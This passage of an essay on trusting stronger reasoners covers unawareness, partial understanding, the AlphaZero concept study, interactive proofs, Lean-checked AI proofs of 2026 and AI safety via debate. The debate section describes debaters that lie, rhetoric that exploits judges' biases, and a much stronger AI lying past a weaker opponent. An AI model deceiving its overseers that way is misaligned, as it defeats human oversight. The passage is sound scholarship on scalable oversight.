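The argument depends on buyers knowing that every seller has a report. Suppose only half of them do, and buyers can't tell which. A seller with a low score can then stay silent and be mistaken for a seller who has no report. The process stops when buyers value a silent seller's car at about 41, and sellers with lower scores stay silent. About 29% of the silent sellers are then hiding a bad report. If 90% of sellers had reports, buyers would value a silent seller's car at about 24.

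A weaker reasoner often can't tell when a speaker has left out evidence, because it takes knowledge of a subject to know what evidence the speaker could have produced. A patient who has never heard of a test won't notice that a doctor has left out its result. The patient could ask another doctor which results to expect. In medical research, public registries list trials before they begin, so outsiders can see when a company hasn't published a trial's results.

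## Claims the hearer lacks the concepts to understand

Checking a speaker's record is harder when the hearer doesn't know what the speaker is claiming. The hiker may understand "that's poison oak" but doubt it because the botanist only glanced at the shrub. Someone who knows school algebra can understand Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, but can't follow Andrew Wiles's proof. Most of that proof is devoted to showing that every semistable elliptic curve over the rational numbers is modular, a claim the same person can't even understand.

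More evidence can settle the hiker's doubt, and smaller steps might help with the proof, but neither would give the algebra student the concepts needed to think about elliptic curves.

### Possibilities missing from an agent's list

In Aumann's model, all agents use the same list of states. Economists represent unawareness by giving agents different lists. In *Unawareness, beliefs, and speculative trade*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2013) use a family of lists, some more detailed than others. Deleting details from a state on a richer list gives a state on a poorer one. An agent whose credences cover only a poorer list is unaware of anything that only a richer list can describe. Unawareness differs from giving a hypothesis zero probability, since an unaware agent has no credence in it at all.

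Suppose Olga owns a company worth $100 million. There is a 50% chance of a lawsuit that would cost it $20 million and, independently, a 50% chance of a new product that would add $20 million. Olga has thought only of the lawsuit, so she values the company at $90 million. Viktor, a potential buyer, has thought only of the product, so he values it at $110 million. At a price of $100 million, each expects to gain $10 million. Yet they have a common prior in the relevant sense, because both sets of credences fit the same probabilities over the four possible combinations of lawsuit and product.

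Olga assumes that Viktor hasn't thought of the lawsuit. As far as she can tell, he values the company at exactly $100 million and is indifferent to the deal. Viktor assumes the same about her. Each can therefore be certain that the other is willing to trade, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. If two people with a common prior were aware of every relevant possibility, they could reach this point only if both expected to break even.

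Heifetz and colleagues show that a common prior still rules out common certainty that both sides strictly prefer to trade. Common certainty is like common knowledge, but with probability 1 in place of knowledge. They also generalise Aumann's theorem to agents with different awareness. *Speculative Trade under Unawareness* (Meier and Schipper, 2014) extends the result about trade to infinitely many states.

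If each side had to pay a $1 million fee to trade, Olga would expect Viktor to refuse. If he willingly paid it, she would have evidence that he had thought of something she hadn't, but she still wouldn't know what. The agreement theorem can't help her with the product itself, because she hasn't formed any credence about it and so neither agrees nor disagrees with Viktor.

These results depend on how one models unawareness. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) uses a single list of states for everyone and gets a different answer. Its example has five states, and Bob can never rule any of them out. Alice knows the state if it is 2, 3 or 4. In state 1 she can't rule out 2 or 3, and in state 5 she can't rule out 3 or 4. Suppose the states are equally likely, and Alice wins $6 from Bob in state 3, wins $1 in states 2 and 4, and pays him $6 in states 1 and 5.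 Alice then expects to gain in every state. Bob also expects to gain, since he would pay out $8 across the five states and collect $12. All of this can be common knowledge. Alice accepts the bet in both state 1 and state 5 because she can't rule out state 3 in either, much as a middling rectangle belonged to several of Clarisse's overlapping sets.

### Why a new hypothesis is not ordinary evidence

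If Viktor mentions the product, each state on Olga's list splits into one with the product and one without, a change that Bayes' rule can't make. Economists use the term reverse Bayesianism for keeping the ratios between the probabilities of the old states. Olga would then still give the lawsuit a 50% probability, but she would have to take a probability for the product from Viktor or investigate for herself.

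A perfect Bayesian could have decided in advance how to respond to anything Viktor might say. Olga couldn't have done this for the product unless she had already thought of it. She could sensibly have set aside 10% for "something I haven't thought of", but she couldn't have updated that 10% properly, because she had no way to work out how probable any evidence would be if the unknown thing were true.

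### Believing a sentence without understanding it

Suppose a mathematician who is right 99% of the time tells the algebra student that every semistable elliptic curve is modular. The student can reasonably be 99% confident that this sentence is true. It is less clear whether the student now believes what the mathematician believes.

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, argues that people can believe things they only partly understand. He describes a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. A doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient accepts the correction. Burge then imagines a community where people use "arthritis" for a wider class of ailments, including some in muscles and bones. The patient's personal history is the same there, but what he says about his thigh could be true. Burge concludes that the actual patient had a false belief about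 arthritis, even though he didn't fully grasp the concept, and that his community's use of the word helped determine what he believed.

Most philosophers accept that people can, like Oscar, have thoughts involving concepts they don't fully grasp, according to Greenberg (2007), in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought*. There is less agreement about what makes this possible. A common answer is that Oscar is willing to defer to people who know better, but *Mental Content Externalism and Social Understanding* (2012) challenges the claim that such willingness gives a speaker the standard concept. Greenberg thinks people can have beliefs involving these concepts without deferring to anyone. On this view, what matters is that the concept's standard applies to them, so that they count as mistaken if they break it.

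The anthropologist Dan Sperber describes cases like the student's differently. In one of his examples, a teacher tells a girl, Lisa, that there are male and female plants. Lisa knows the difference between men and women but can't see what that difference could be in a plant. She trusts her teacher, so she accepts the statement. Sperber thinks she stores the half-understood idea inside a belief she does understand, that what the teacher said is true. She may later work out what the statement means, or she may go on repeating it without ever settling on one meaning.

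On Burge's view, testimony can pass on the belief itself. Oscar can tell his sister that he has arthritis, and she can look up the right treatment. On Sperber's view, Lisa receives a sentence, a reason to accept it, and whatever part of its meaning she can understand. The philosopher François Recanati takes a position closer to Burge's. He argues that what Lisa accepts has a definite meaning, fixed by how the teacher uses the words, even if she can't say what that meaning is.

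The two accounts suit different cases. Oscar knows that arthritis is a painful disease, that his father might have had it and that doctors treat it, so it seems natural to say he has beliefs about it. Sperber's account better fits the algebra student, who knows almost nothing about elliptic curves. In both cases the hearer's credence can match the speaker's, but hardly anything except more testimony can give the student a reason to revise the 99%. If a computer search turned up a curve that looked like a counterexample, the student would have to ask how seriously to take it, while the mathematician would already know.

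### Whether testimony can transmit understanding

A hearer may want more than a true belief. Jäger counts true belief, knowledge and understanding among the goods that make someone an authority. In Duncan Pritchard's example, a parent tells a young child that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The child now knows why it burned down but has no idea how wiring could start a fire, and so doesn't really understand why it happened.

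Alison Hills argues that testimony can't normally transmit this kind of understanding, because understanding is partly an ability. Someone who understands why the house burned down can explain it in their own words and apply the explanation to similar cases, for instance by seeing that a frayed lamp cord is dangerous too. The child can repeat the parent's explanation but can't do either.

Kenneth Boyd replies that some understanding is easy enough to pass on. An adult who hears that the sink won't drain because a spoon is stuck in the pipe understands the problem at once. Hills could answer that the adult already had the ability and only needed a fact. Either way, the explanation was enough only because the adult could already work out how a stuck spoon would block a drain. Testimony should therefore transmit understanding least well where the capability gap is widest.

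Federica Malfatti argues that a speaker can produce understanding in others by relaying a good theory the speaker doesn't understand, as a teacher might by reading out a textbook explanation. Jäger and Malfatti argue in *The social fabric of understanding* that authorities should help others to understand, and that this takes "epistemic empathy", an ability to see the subject from the learner's point of view.

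### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The chess program AlphaZero taught itself to play at a superhuman level without studying human games, but it doesn't explain its moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its internal calculations for ideas that strong human players might not have, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

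The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the space of activity inside AlphaZero's neural network. To find one, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with worse sequences that it had considered and rejected. They looked for a vector v such that, at every step t,

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

Here z⁺(t) is the network's activity in the preferred sequence and z⁻(t) is its activity in a rejected one. If the concept is something AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed. Among the vectors meeting these conditions, the researchers chose one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to leave most entries at zero. They could then search for other positions where the same vector separated good plans from bad ones, and use those positions as puzzles.

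To find which vectors were useful for teaching, the researchers tested them on an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They picked a version that chose the same move as the finished program on fewer than 20% of a concept's puzzles, then trained it on some of those puzzles and tested it on others. It improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

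The researchers also wanted concepts that were new to people. They tried to reconstruct each remaining vector from patterns of network activity in AlphaZero's games, and separately from those in grandmasters' games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1%.

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. In the first phase they solved puzzles without help, in the second they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and in the third they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random. They never named a concept or told the players which puzzles shared one.

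| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players solved 25% of the puzzles before studying the concepts and 47% afterwards. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further to draw a pawn forward, then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's defences enough for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later. The player who studied the concept behind this puzzle solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

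### What so small a study can show

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but this looks too small, because any set of whole-number changes that fits these results has a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain could still be statistically significant, though by a smaller margin. As a simpler check, if each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would have risen about 5% of the time.

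Schut and colleagues' study of grandmasters also had no comparison group. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's strange plans, a grandmaster might just start looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. They had used random positions as a comparison when teaching the weaker AlphaZero, and could have given random positions to a second group of grandmasters too. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a study with more of these controls, in which people learned basic chess tactics with useful explanations, empty ones or none. But chess teachers already knew those tactics.

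The grandmaster study counted a move as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero and don't show whether the players won more games. The study also used only the few concepts that a weaker program had managed to learn, so it is a poor guide to how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire.

The grandmasters, too, already had relevant concepts. They knew about sacrifices and weakened kings, and AlphaZero combined these ideas in ways that one grandmaster called "not natural". Their position was more like Olga's after Viktor mentions the product than like the algebra student's. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "alien concepts" for ideas that a machine relies on but nobody can translate into human terms. The chess study can't show whether AlphaZero has any, because its method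 selected only concepts that could be taught.

Even so, the study is encouraging for concepts like these, which the researchers had trouble putting into words, because the players seem to have learned something from examples alone. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests having a language model give examples of a concept and quiz a person to find gaps in their understanding. Researchers would then test whether the person could predict how the concept applied to new cases. This would test understanding more directly than asking for the best move, which a player might find for some other reason.

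### Later work on learning from game engines

Language models might supply the explanations that AlphaZero doesn't. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) judged explanations of chess moves by how well their ideas carried over to new positions. Leading models did surprisingly badly when asked directly, because they often described surface features of the board. Press and Golubev then had the models look for properties that appeared after the engine's move but not after the alternative, and the models' average score nearly tripled. The scoring is automatic, so it doesn't show that a person would learn from the explanations.

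There is more evidence about human players in Go, where professionals have trained with superhuman programs since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that human play improved as players moved away from traditional strategies.

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the unsettled areas of the board depend on each other in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This interdependence peaked in 2016–2019 and has stayed high, which brings professional play closer to that of Go engines. But the rise began around 2008, before AlphaGo, so AlphaGo can't explain all of it. Weaker Go programs were improving at about that time, but the data can't show whether players learned from them.

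Professionals may also have adopted the engines' style faster than the skill behind it. In games that are still balanced, professionals' error rate climbs steadily through the late middlegame as unresolved fights accumulate, while that of a mixed group of engines appears to stay low.

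## Claims a weaker reasoner can check

A speaker can give a much weaker hearer the means to confirm some claims without trusting the speaker at all. The algebra student, by contrast, had to take the mathematician's word about elliptic curves.

### Finding an answer and checking one

In 1876, the mathematician Édouard Lucas showed that the 21-digit number 2⁶⁷ − 1 isn't prime, but his method didn't reveal its factors. Frank Nelson Cole announced them in 1903:

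193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927

Cole reportedly spent three years of Sundays looking for the two factors of 2^67 − 1. Dividing by each prime in turn would have taken more than ten million divisions to reach the smaller one. Checking Cole's answer takes one long multiplication, which a patient schoolchild could do on paper.

The two factors are a certificate, which is evidence that takes far less effort or skill to check than to find. A hearer who multiplies them doesn't need to know who Cole was or whether he was honest. Bob learned how reliable Alice was in general by checking 60 of her answers, whereas Cole's factors settle this one claim, even if he was wrong about everything else.

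The gap between finding and checking can be just as wide for an ordinary proof. In *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved*, Aaronson discusses Hao Huang's proof of a conjecture that other researchers had spent years trying to prove, and estimates that finding the proof was hundreds of thousands or millions of times harder than fully grasping it.

A claim that something exists is the easiest kind to certify, because the speaker can produce an example. No single example can establish that nothing of some kind exists, so that claim is harder to certify.

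### A conversation that proves two graphs are different

In mathematics, a graph is a set of dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs are the same apart from their labels if renaming the dots of one turns it into the other, and that renaming is a certificate that they are the same. The obvious way to be sure that two graphs are different is to try every renaming, but graphs with 50 dots have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible renamings.

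In the 1980s, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way for a prover to convince a much weaker verifier that two graphs are different. Suppose Alice can compare any two graphs, however large, while Bob can only toss coins and shuffle labels. They repeat three steps:

1. Bob secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. He copies that graph, shuffles the labels at random and shows Alice the result.
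3. Alice tells him which graph he started with.

In a small case with six dots, the first graph is a hexagon, with lines 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 5–6 and 6–1, and the second is two separate triangles. Bob flips a coin, gets the hexagon, shuffles its labels and shows Alice the lines 1–4, 1–6, 2–6, 2–5, 3–5 and 3–4. She follows them from 1 to 6, 2, 5, 3, 4 and back to 1. They form a single loop, so Bob must have started with the hexagon.

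Now suppose Alice is lying, and both graphs are hexagons with different labels. There are 60 different ways to label a hexagon, and Bob's shuffle is equally likely to produce any of them, whichever graph he chose. What he shows Alice therefore gives her no information about the coin. However powerful she is, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is

(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

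or about one in a million. For Bob, 20 correct answers have a likelihood ratio of about a million in favour of the graphs being different. Even if he had started out giving that only a one-in-a-million chance, he should now be at about 51%, and ten more rounds would take him to 99.9%. With testimony, the likelihood ratio depends on the speaker's honesty and competence, but here Bob can make it as large as he likes.

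Bob learns only that the graphs differ, not how. He also can't convince anyone else by showing them a transcript of the conversation, because he and Alice could have agreed on the answers beforehand. A reader would have to take his word that he kept the coin secret.

### Proofs about enormous numbers of cases

Computer scientists call this kind of conversation an interactive proof, and IP is the class of yes-or-no problems that have one. The number of steps the verifier takes may grow no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. Around 1990, Adi Shamir proved that the two classes are identical, building on a method by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan.

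PSPACE includes some very hard problems, such as deciding whether a player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A complete winning strategy could be far too long to write down, so Alice can't give Bob a list of moves to check. The theorem shows that she could still convince him by answering a manageable number of questions.

The method turns a claim about many cases into a claim about polynomials. Suppose a rule requires at least one of x and y to be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the polynomial x + y − xy equals 1 when the rule holds and 0 when it doesn't. Its values over the four combinations of x and y add up to 3, the number of combinations that satisfy the rule. Bob wants to check this total without going through the combinations himself. Alice first sums the polynomial over both values of y and gives him the resulting polynomial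 in x. The table shows what happens if she tells the truth, and if she claims that the total is 4.

| Step | Alice claims 3 | Alice claims 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's polynomial in x | x + 1 | 2x + 1 |
| Bob adds its values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Bob picks x = 5 at random and works out its value there | 6 | 11 |
| Alice's polynomial in y, to justify that value | 5 − 4y | 5 + y |
| Bob adds its values at 0 and 1 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 5 + 6 = 11 |
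| Bob picks y = 7 at random and works out its value there | −23 | 12 |
| Bob calculates x + y − xy himself | −23 | −23 |

To defend a false total, Alice has to give a false polynomial, which almost always commits her to another false value. She avoids this only if Bob picks a number at which her polynomial agrees with the true one, which here means x = 0 or y = 0. With 50 variables there are over a quadrillion combinations, but the conversation takes only 50 rounds. If the polynomials have degree 3 or less, each false one agrees with the true one at no more than three numbers. If Bob picks from a quintillion numbers each time, the chance that he accepts a false total is less than one in a quadrillion.

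The theorem guarantees that Bob can check Alice's answer, but it assumes that she, as the prover, has unlimited computing power. Even if she is honest, she has to work out sums over all those combinations, which may be beyond any real expert or machine.

The theorem also assumes a mathematically precise question. This is one of Nayebi's objections to using it to support debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. The result no longer holds in general when the verifier must consult human judgment as a black box. The last line of the table suggests why, since Bob could calculate the polynomial at x = 5 and y = 7 because he had a formula for it. A person can judge whether an actual reply is harmful, but cannot judge one in which "polite" equals 5 and "accurate" equals 7.

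### Three mathematical results of 2026

Mathematicians and computer scientists accepted three striking AI-assisted results in 2026, for quite different reasons. The first was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerned polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. It held that if a map's Jacobian determinant, a measure of how it stretches space near each point, is a non-zero constant, then some other polynomial map reverses it. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, gives a map from (x, y, z) to three new numbers:

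A = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

B = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

C = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. For the second input, A = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, which anyone who can add fractions can confirm. Checking that the determinant is always −2 takes a little calculus and some longer algebra. Finding the map was much harder. Tao considers it highly unlikely that anyone could have found it by brute force, because the cancellations in the determinant require about 1,300 equations to hold, and a typical polynomial of this degree has far fewer coefficients to adjust.

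Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found the counterexample with the company's AI model Claude Fable. The Monash Lens article *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* reports that he announced it in a very casual social media post. The tone didn't matter, since readers could do the algebra themselves. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also checked it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the same day.

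Four months later, Alpöge, again working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge wrote the proof, about 17 million lines long, in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps.

The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines long, and nobody read all of it. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) recorded the computer checks as they finished. The code compiled without errors and used only Lean's three standard axioms. One independently written checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes, and another did so in just over three. Anyone with a large enough computer can download the files and repeat these checks.

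Pesce (2026) argues in *Limits of Truth* that nobody can outsmart a proof checker, because it has no mind to outsmart. But a checker can still have a bug. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that Lean had one that affected its soundness, the guarantee that it won't accept false proofs. A stronger prover might also be better at finding such flaws. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that these versions are unlikely to share a bug. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the checkers have also been formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

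People who accepted the Riemann proof were therefore relying on these programs and on experts who had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, not on anyone's understanding of the proof. Alpöge said he was presenting the argument before mastering the mathematics around it (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The mathematician Daniel Litt thought the proof very likely correct but said no human understood it yet (ENTER.CO, *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*).

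The third result was a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer usually can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. A startup called Physical Superintelligence found the proof using an unreleased Anthropic model. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) admits that he has not yet understood the proof, but he believes it because Lean had accepted it and experts had read and understood it. Four of those experts had already written an exposition.

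Aaronson's second reason is testimony, even though he proposed the conjecture himself. Testimony alone would have been weaker, because experts can miss mistakes. In 2019, two mathematicians announced a proof of the same conjecture, and Aaronson wrote about it in his post *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*. According to an update to the post, they later withdrew the proof after a colleague found a flaw in one lemma.

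### Whether accepting a computer's proof is testimony

Philosophers argued about computer proofs long before Lean existed. In the 1970s, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their proof needed a computer to check nearly 2,000 configurations.

Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer proof of the four-colour theorem introduced a new kind of mathematical knowledge. A mathematician can work through all of a traditional proof, but nobody had done that for this one. People who believed the theorem were relying partly on the empirical claim that the computer and its program had worked properly. Tymoczko compared them to imaginary Martians who accept results because a genius named Simon says so, even when they can't follow his reasoning. On his view, mathematicians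 have better grounds for trusting a computer than the Martians have for trusting Simon, but they are still appealing to an authority.

Burge, who devised the arthritis example, replied in 1998. He accepted the comparison with testimony but denied that it made the knowledge empirical. Like the non-reductionists, he thought that people are entitled by default to accept an intelligible statement. They need their eyes or ears to take the statement in, but what they see or hear isn't part of their justification. A mathematician similarly relies on memory during a long proof without citing it as a premise. Burge thought that people could be entitled to accept a computer's output in the same way, because the computer's workings ultimately depend on its designers' reasoning. Someone could then know the four-colour theorem a priori (independently of experience) by relying on a computer's output.

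This default entitlement helps less when the hearer has a specific reason for doubt, such as a recent bug in the checker. The hearer then needs evidence that the checker worked, as Tymoczko said. But human and computer proofs differ less sharply than he suggested. Twelve referees spent four years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and reported that they were 99% certain of it. As Pesce recounts, Hales then led a project to write the proof in a form that a computer could check, and the check succeeded in 2014. It gave mathematicians more confidence in the proof than the referees had.

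Lean also differs from Simon in who must be trusted. The Martians had to trust the same mind that found the results. With the Riemann proof, one program found the argument and others checked it, so a hearer can trust the checkers without trusting Claude. Someone who runs a checker is using an instrument, like a thermometer. Most people will only hear that the proof passed, so they rely on ordinary testimony from whoever ran the checker.

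### Whether the proof is of the right claim

A checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement. Somebody still has to confirm that the statement means what people think it means. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would discover this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, and a checker would accept a one-line proof.

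This risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis. The formal statement takes only two lines of code, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported one well before there was a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library.

Other statements depend on much more code. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. To be sure what it proves, a reader would have to understand about 5,600 lines of definitions from a library that an AI wrote. Xena reports that its author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. According to Xena, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That is reasonable, since a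 wrong definition would probably have made the classification false.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from later in the paper. Someone who knows only that a paper comes with Lean code should therefore be less than 90% confident that the code covers the main result.

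Understanding the proof can help with this problem, because someone who follows the argument is likely to notice if it leads to the wrong conclusion. The code for the Aaronson-Ambainis proof came with a note that a human must confirm that its formal statement matches the published conjecture, according to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026). The experts who understood the proof were well placed to do that. But in October, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently so far understood almost none of OpenAI's new proofs.

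A hearer can also misunderstand a correct theorem. Aaronson complains that a widely followed computer scientist took the new result to mean the end of "quantum supremacy", when it rules out only one kind of quantum advantage, which few experts expected. The algebra student could run a checker on the Riemann files and see it accept the proof without knowing what the zeta function is.

### Claims with no certificate

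Many claims aren't precise enough for a formal proof, and logic alone can't prove even a precise claim about the world. An engineer can prove that a bridge will hold a given load if its steel has a given strength, but someone has to test the steel to find out whether it is that strong.

A forecast comes with no certificate that would let a weaker reasoner check it when it is made. In Herodotus's account, which Pesce retells, King Croesus of Lydia tested which oracles he could trust by having messengers ask them what he was doing at that moment. Delphi correctly answered that he was boiling a tortoise and a lamb in a bronze pot. Croesus then asked whether to attack Persia, and Delphi replied that he would destroy a great empire. He attacked, and the empire he destroyed was his own. He could check the first answer at once, but he could check the second only by going to war.

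People can score a forecast once they know the outcome, but a single outcome is weak evidence of who forecasts better. If one forecaster put the chance of rain at 90% and another put it at 60%, a wet day favours the first by a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. People never get to score some forecasts. If an engineer warns that a town will flood unless it builds a wall, and the town builds one, nobody finds out whether the warning was right.

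Historians can sometimes produce something close to a certificate for a particular fact, such as a dated letter showing that a minister knew about a plan. But no document could show that a war would have broken out even if the minister had resigned. A historian who makes that claim is weighing many pieces of evidence, and another historian could check each piece and still weigh them differently.

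Moral claims are even harder to check, because people disagree about what counts as evidence for them. A weaker reasoner can check whether someone's moral views contradict each other. If a speaker says all lying is wrong and then defends a particular lie, the speaker must give up at least one of those claims, but logic doesn't determine which.

When hearers can't check a claim directly, they have to consider more carefully who is making it. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, gives the example of a conservative policy institute that argues for a carbon tax. Its argument is different evidence from the same argument made by a group that everyone expected to favour the tax, because an institute that goes against its usual position may lose something by doing so. But a speaker who knows that audiences reason this way can make a concession just to seem honest.

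## Judging arguments made by stronger speakers

A hearer who can't check a claim can look for someone who disagrees with it and is as capable as the original speaker. A mayor who doubts an engineer's advice about flood defences could ask a second engineer to find fault with it. Even without knowing any engineering, the mayor might recognise a mistake once someone had pointed it out.

### Setting two speakers against each other

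Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems through debate for tasks that people can't judge unaided. Two equally capable systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each system gains by exposing the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

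"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two debaters, Alice and Bob, advise a judge on where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. Neither lists everything relevant about the two places. If both debaters are good enough, they will go straight to the points that decide the question, so the judge can learn the answer from a short exchange.

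A debate can also settle a question that is too big for the judge to work through. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers from 1 to 16, when there are really six. Bob asks how many are in each half. If she correctly says four for 1 to 8, she has to say three for 9 to 16, which is one too many. Bob challenges that half, and she has to split it again. After four splits, she is defending a claim the judge can check about a single number, such as that 15 is prime. For numbers up to a billion, about 30 splits would be enough.

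Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect play, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class that interactive proofs also cover. Their theorem allows the debaters unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed debates in which the side with the correct answer has the higher expected score even when its computing power is limited.

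The 2018 paper also reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple image-recognition program that saw only six pixels of each image. Given six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. The researchers then had an honest debater and a liar take turns choosing the pixels. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to one false answer in advance, and 74.4% if any wrong answer from the judge counted as a win for the liar. Both debaters could see the whole image, and neither could lie about a pixel. The researchers used the debaters' greater knowledge as a substitute for better reasoning.

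### What the judge has to be able to do

The theory assumes that the judge judges the last step correctly. Irving and colleagues worried that human judges might get it wrong, because people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the other's rebuttal may rely on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't.

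The last step may also involve concepts the judge lacks, but this need not matter if the step is purely logical. The algebra student could confirm that if every semistable elliptic curve is modular, and this curve is semistable, then this curve is modular. But experts often use unfamiliar concepts informally, in ways that nobody can reduce to purely logical steps.

A debate also follows one line of argument, while some questions, such as the historian's about the war, depend on many considerations together. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary, but they aren't sure this would work in general. They also assume that the debaters are about equally strong. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may tell lies that he can't refute.

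Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that rhetoric designed to exploit common biases moves human judges towards the side that uses it, whether or not that side is right.

### One adviser or two

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested both methods on claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. The advisers were copies of the language model GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources. In consultancy, the adviser argued for the true answer half the time, at random. Judges gave an answer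 before and after three rounds of argument, in 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

| Judges | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Correct before lone adviser | Correct after lone adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
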